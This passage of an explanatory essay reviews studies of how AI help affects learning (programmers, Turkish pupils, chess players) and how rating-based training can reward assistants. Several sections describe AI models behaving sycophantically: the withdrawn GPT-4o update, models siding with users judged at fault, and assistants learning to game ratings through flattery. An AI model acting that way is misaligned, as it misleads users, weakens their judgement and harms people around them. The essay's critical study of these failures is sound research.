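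### Programmers, pupils and undergraduates

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning a tool they might use at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the control group on the 27-point test, a gap of about 15 percentage points (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people in the control group did not.

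Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked. Four people who handed over all the coding took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Another four, who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. These groups are very small, and the people in the last one may already have been struggling.

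The four who delegated everything may have made a sensible choice. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says participants knew a quiz was coming but were encouraged to work as quickly as possible. They received a flat $150, and most probably didn't plan to use Trio again.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During four 90-minute maths sessions, some pupils practised with their books and notes, some with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam that they took alone. The hints version raised practice results by 127 per cent and largely removed the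 harm to exam scores, but, as KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* points out, its users did no better on the exam than pupils who had practised without AI.

An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI, including ordinary ChatGPT, scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and 0.27 higher a week later. Most AI users asked it to explain things, and only 16 per cent of the students with access used it to draft their answers. However, the AI group also broke the rules more often during the test, which may have raised their scores.

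These students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, so they had a reason to learn. The participants in Liu and colleagues' study and in Shen and Tamkin's had no such incentive. This may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, though the tasks also differed. A researcher could test this by repeating the fractions experiment and paying a random half of the participants for each problem they later solve alone. If the harm disappeared in that half, the original participants probably saw no reason to learn.

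### When giving up a skill is a good trade

Few people regret being unable to take a square root by hand. Suppose delegating a task saves a programmer 20 minutes today, but she will lose five hours if she ever has to fix similar code without AI. Delegating saves her time on average if the chance of having to do so is below 1 in 15, or about 7 per cent. A colleague with a β of 0.7 counts the five hours as three and a half, so he delegates whenever the chance is below about 10 per cent.

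The two programmers behave differently only when the chance of having to manage without an assistant is between 7 and 10 per cent. If it is 2 per cent, both delegate and both are right to, although one of them has a self-control problem. A low score on an unaided quiz would therefore not show that either had chosen badly. As assistants become more capable and easier to reach, that chance falls and the case for delegating improves.

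But a skill can matter even when AI is always available. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind in finding errors, a skill needed to check an assistant's code. A skill's value may also depend on its level. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a labour market in which AI replaces people of intermediate ability, while basic literacy and advanced expertise keep their value. A worker in that market has little reason to stop at the intermediate level. But if she must pass through it to reach the advanced level, she may give up more than she realises by delegating the work that would have helped her get there.

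### Chess players with a help button

Chess provides a better test, because players can't use an assistant in competition. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) describes a 12-week training programme that Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran for 216 chess club members, about half of them 18 or younger. All received automatic tips at important moments, and a randomly chosen group could also press a button for help whenever they liked.

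Chess players who could press a button for AI help during training improved by only 30 per cent, while those without the button improved by 64 per cent, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Players with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. The gap in improvement was still there weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. The players knew that pressing the button was bad for their chess, and one said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on."

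These people had joined a training programme to acquire the skill, so it is hard to explain this as a sensible decision to give it up. They don't seem to have been trading progress for fun either, since many said the button made training less rewarding. The group with the button also played 24 per cent fewer training games, which may account for some of the difference in learning.

This is the strongest evidence so far that people use AI help against their own aims, but it is incomplete. The players described their attitude to the button in surveys and interviews after the training, and the published accounts don't report how often they had intended to press it. Some may have wanted to win the training games, which the button helped them do. The rise from five requests to 11 could reflect either weakening self-control or a habit that a player accepted.

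### Evidence that would show a self-control problem

Researchers could ask players on Monday whether they want the help button in Thursday's game, then ask again on Thursday when they reach a difficult position. A player might have a good reason to change her mind if the position is harder than she expected. But Poulidis and colleagues found that help did the most damage on problems that were difficult but within the player's reach, and had little effect on trivial or hopeless ones. A player who wants to improve should therefore save her requests for positions she can't solve herself. If she plans on Monday to do that, but on Thursday keeps asking for help with positions she could have solved, the difficulty of the game does little to justify the change.

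Charging for each request would be a less informative way to identify compulsive use. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more help when it cost less. This doesn't show that their use was compulsive, because people who stick to their plans also respond to prices.

Stronger evidence would come from people who give something up to restrict their own access. Some students who tried *HelpCoach* (2026), a tool designed to help them without just handing over solutions, were interested in using it for future learning. One said they would use it for assignments instead of an outside chatbot because they could learn without having to "stay stuck." But the students gave up nothing by saying this in an interview, and they might choose differently the night before a deadline. A researcher could ask how much they would pay to have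 direct answers locked for a term. The researcher should also offer a contract that requires them to ask for *more* answers, since many of the gym members in Carrera and colleagues' experiment accepted both contracts to go more often and contracts to go less often.

The researcher should also make these offers to people who rarely use AI. With the numbers from the earlier reversal example, someone with a δ of 0.8 works alone, but AI still lowers the value of her first period from 0.472 to 0.272. She would pay up to 0.2 to have it removed while she learns, which her usage would not reveal.

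Forecasts can also show whether students misjudge how AI affects their learning. Students could earn money for accurately predicting their score on an unaided test before taking it. There are already signs that people misjudge AI's effects. The Turkish pupils misjudged how much they had learned, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

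Someone who overestimates her learning in this way may have no trouble resisting temptation. She might stop copying answers once she saw her real score, so regular tests without AI could be enough. They would probably do less for the chess players, who already knew how the button was hurting them.

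## Training and evaluating assistants for lasting benefit

A pupil who copies a correct answer from an assistant may give it a thumbs-up, then discover in an exam weeks later that she learned nothing. If the developer trains the next version on her rating, the training will reinforce giving answers that pupils can copy without learning.

### What a rating leaves out

Developers get ratings from paid raters and from users. Paid raters usually compare responses to other people's requests and are never affected by the results. Users rate answers to their own questions, but only when they choose to.

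A common way to turn such choices into a training signal is to give each response a score, r, and assume that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a woman asks whether she was right to walk out of her sister's birthday dinner. A flattering response pleases her by 8 units and a frank one by 6. If her choices follow the formula, she picks the flattering response 88 per cent of the time, and the scoring model learns to score it 2 units higher. She follows the flattering response's advice and doesn't ring her sister, and the quarrel makes her 5 units worse off over the next month. The flattering response was therefore worth only 3 units to her, half as much as the frank one, but the scoring model's training data doesn't include the 5-unit loss.

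Collecting more ratings of this kind would not help, because everyone would give them before the quarrel got worse. Even a month later, the woman might blame her sister instead of the advice. The quarrel also hurts the sister, but nobody asks her to rate the advice. Ratings are more useful when problems appear quickly, as when a programmer runs the assistant's code and it fails.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

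On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

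OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank response 7 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 8. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the scores are

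frank: 7(1 − w) + 5w

flattering: 5(1 − w) + 8w

The frank response scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. At 0.35 it leads by 6.3 to 6.05, but at 0.45 it trails by 6.1 to 6.35. Training at that weight would reward flattery, even though the main signal still counts for more than half of the score.

The update looked good in OpenAI's prepared tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

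In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The ratings are a likely cause of the sycophancy, but how much they contributed is unknown, because OpenAI gave no figures for the ratings or the weights and did not report training the same model without the new signal. OpenAI also thinks that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

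### Why flattering advice gets good ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which other users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

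The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which the researchers had randomly set to be sycophantic or critical.

After a single conversation about a real conflict, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt 1.04 points more strongly, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Yet across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted their source more and were more inclined to return to it.

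Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI detectably changed how people judged the dispute. A developer could therefore make an assistant sound less warm without improving its advice. The appeal of warmth faded over a month in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The appeal of flattery may fade too, but the dispute experiments couldn't test this because they involved only one exchange.

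The experiments had no neutral reply, so we can't tell how much people rewarded flattery and how much they punished criticism. Training on their approval would favour flattery in either case. Whether people would later regret following the advice is less clear. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people may have been right not to apologise. Fault was clearer in the imagined disputes, but those participants had no relationship to lose. The researchers did not ask anyone weeks later how things turned out.

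Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that they misjudged the advice rather than gave in to temptation. A time limit would do little for such people. They would need a less biased assistant, or a way to find out that theirs was biased.

### Conversations that put users' judgement at risk

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that a user might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or hand over actions that ought to reflect her own values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential".

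Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development. These figures count risks whether or not harm followed. For example, someone who asks an assistant to write a break-up message may send it, be glad she did and have lost nothing she values.

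To find out how users rated such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a judgement or taken an action against her own values | Well below average |

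Users seem to have rated conversations lower when they noticed the harm, but not when they still believed what they had been told. We would expect this if approval doesn't reflect harms that people discover later. However, the result in the last row is partly true by definition, because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me".

The ratings cover whole conversations from people who chose to give them, and we don't know how the same people would have rated a different response. The risks also became more common in rated conversations during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users, or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

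Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score responses in training. They wrote 360 requests designed to draw out risky responses, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the scoring model to pick the best of a growing number of answers, which imitates increasingly strong training. The share of risky responses changed little. The scoring model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, therefore did not reward risky ones as raw thumbs-up ratings might, but it did not discourage them either. The requests were artificial and the method of identifying risky responses was sometimes unreliable, so the test may have missed a small effect.

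### What developers say and what they publish

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it does not judge ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks. It says it cares more about whether people do what they came to do, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Daniel's nightly use would count as a success by that measure.

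In the same post, OpenAI introduced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. The example has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which records whether the person had meant to stop. The reminder could help someone who has lost track of time, but it would interrupt Ruth as readily as Daniel. OpenAI gave no data on how many people take the break or whether they are glad they did.

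Anthropic uses a different standard. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values it wants Claude to have. It says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve.

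Unlike a measure of time spent, this standard distinguishes the chess players from a programmer who will never use a code library again. But Claude has to apply the standard using what people tell it. If Daniel never mentions that he meant to stop at ten past ten, a long conversation about Rome gives little sign that anything is wrong. Helen's tastes may have changed through using a chatbot, so even her sincere endorsement doesn't settle whether using it benefits her.

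| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | People do what they came for, then get back to their lives | People rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection |
| Measured | Return visits; ratings, comparisons and usage patterns in trials of new versions | Signs of disempowerment in conversations; users' ratings |
| Published | An account of the 2025 mistake, without figures; the earlier trial with the MIT Media Lab | How common the signs are, by severity and topic; how users rate such conversations |
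| Stated without results | Break reminders keep people in control of their time | Claude avoids encouraging reliance that people would not endorse |

Anthropic says it will report where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in the system cards it publishes about new models. Transcripts alone can't show whether people endorse their reliance on Claude, so the company would also have to ask them, preferably some time after they had used it.

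### Why a measure weakens when it becomes a target

Thumbs-down ratings can be a good warning sign but a poor training target. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which is usually summarised as the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Suppose that a response's rating is the sum of its lasting benefit, B, and its flattery, F, and that these vary independently in a bell curve. When one response gets a rating one point higher than another, its lasting benefit is higher on average by

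variance of B / (variance of B + variance of F)

Suppose a rating is the sum of benefit and flattery, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 1. A one-point rise in the rating then means 0.8 points more benefit on average. During training, the model learns many new ways to flatter, because flattery is often easier to produce than a better answer. If the variance of flattery grows to 16, a one-point rise means only 0.2 points more benefit, even though people rate answers the same way as before.

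The same could happen to any better measure a developer adopts. An assistant trained on weekly satisfaction might learn to remind people, just before the survey, how much they had achieved. One trained to keep people within their planned time might encourage them to plan longer sessions.

A developer can keep a measure reliable by using it only to check the assistant after training. Using it to choose which version to release still makes it somewhat less reliable. If a company tests 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the best score, that score will be about 1.9 standard errors above average by luck alone. The company should therefore test the chosen version again on new users, and could leave the final check to an outside evaluator whose questions the company hasn't seen.

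### A practical evaluation

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its assistant is better for people than the current one. It could recruit volunteers who agree to share their logs and randomly give half of them the new version for eight weeks. The number of people needed in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and the trial should detect it four times out of five. For a difference of 0.1, the size of the fall in loneliness in the ChatGPT trial, this gives 1,568 people in each group, or about 3,100 in all. The company could collect six kinds of evidence from them:

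| Evidence | What it would detect | Likely errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use, asked beforehand | Sessions that run past the user's plan | People may state ideals, or overrun for good reasons | Low: one question on some days |
| Optional limits, offered at random | Use that people want to prevent, and how far a limit reduces it | Naive users decline; others switch to another assistant | Moderate: engineering work and perhaps lost revenue |
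| Ratings just after use and a week later | Approval that turns into regret | Faded memories, passing moods and missing answers | Moderate: payments to keep people answering |
| Forecasts compared with logs | Users who don't foresee their own use | General optimism; people adjusting their use to match a forecast | Low in money, but requires access to private logs |
| Outcomes without the assistant | Loss of skills, sleep or company that ratings miss | Testing skills that people don't need; missing slow effects | High: tests and follow-up over several months |
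| Spread across users | Harm to a minority hidden by a good average | Mistaking chance differences for real ones | High: more participants and stronger privacy protection |

Asking people about their intended use could itself make them stop on time, so the company should ask only on randomly chosen days and compare use on those days with use on the others. When someone goes past the time they intended, the company could briefly ask whether anything had changed. Daniel would sometimes mention a tax letter, but usually he would have no reason to give.

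A random half of each group could receive the optional limit, with a short delay before anyone can override it. This would show how much use the limit prevents. To test whether it prevents more use with the new version, the company would need about four times as many people to detect a difference of 0.1 between the two groups, because it would be comparing two uncertain estimates.

Delayed ratings are most useful when the company compares them between versions. Suppose the average ratings out of 100 are:

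| Version | Just after use | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 74 | 72 |
| New | 81 | 66 |

A company that looked only at the first column would release the new version. Memories fade with both versions, so fading alone is unlikely to explain why the new one falls 15 points and the current one 2. But if the people who most regret their use stop answering, even the 66 is too high, so the company should report how many people in each group answered.

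Any payments for accurate forecasts should be small, because large ones would turn the forecast into a commitment device by giving people a reason to stop when they reach it.

The company could choose the unaided tests by asking people at the start which abilities they want to keep or gain. A student learning statistics would take a statistics test without AI, while someone who just wants her invoices done would not be tested on invoicing. This follows Anthropic's standard of endorsed reliance more closely than giving everyone the same test. For other outcomes, such as sleep, people could share data from a watch or phone.

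An average gain can hide serious harm to some users. If 90 per cent of users gain 2 units and 10 per cent lose 8, the average is still a gain of 1 unit. The company should therefore report how many people exceeded their planned use or regretted their use, and by how much. Some users will appear badly affected just by chance. To estimate how much of the variation is due to chance, the company could calculate each person's overruns separately for odd and even weeks. If the two figures have a correlation of 0.4 across users, only about 40 per cent of the variation between people in either set of weeks reflects lasting differences.

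The company should decide in advance which results would stop the release. The best evidence of compulsive use would be that people exceed their plans for no new reason, regret it a week later and use the assistant less when they have a limit. Helen would exceed her plans but give good ratings a week later. No extra data would settle whether her plans or her later ratings should count, so the company should report people like her separately instead of letting them cancel out in an average.

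Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could also train models on long-term outcomes, not just immediate satisfaction. This is difficult because a later rating covers many responses. If a weekly rating is the average of how 200 responses turned out, one response that was 10 points worse lowers it by only 0.05 points, so a developer would need a great many ratings to learn which responses people came to regret. It might learn more by asking about single pieces of advice, for example by asking a woman who was advised not to ring her sister whether she is glad she didn't.

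### Where the law draws the line

The European Union has mainly acted against design features. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including its infinite scroll, broke the Digital Services Act by pushing people into "autopilot mode". TikTok rejects the findings, and could be fined up to 6 per cent of its parent's global turnover (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding on Facebook and Instagram in July (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). Its KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act are still proposals. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would let people switch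 off addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that it leaves too much to users. This is a fair criticism for naive users, who see no need for a switch. Turning such features off by default would help them more, and Ruth could turn them back on.

California and New York rely more on age. In 2024 both states passed laws restricting "addictive feeds" for minors. The laws define these feeds largely by whether a platform uses data about a person to choose what to show them, so a feed can qualify without anyone overusing it. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind all users at the same interval that the chatbot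 is not human. Daniel is an adult who stops after two hours, so he would see neither reminder.

American courts hearing claims about social media addiction ask whether a product injured a particular person. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in one of thousands of such cases, brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A randomised trial can show that a feature harms people on average, but a jury has to decide whether it harmed the plaintiff, and nobody can observe what her life would have been like without it. An injury test can cover serious harm that a list of banned features would miss, but it offers little to someone who loses an hour's sleep a night and still has his health and his job.
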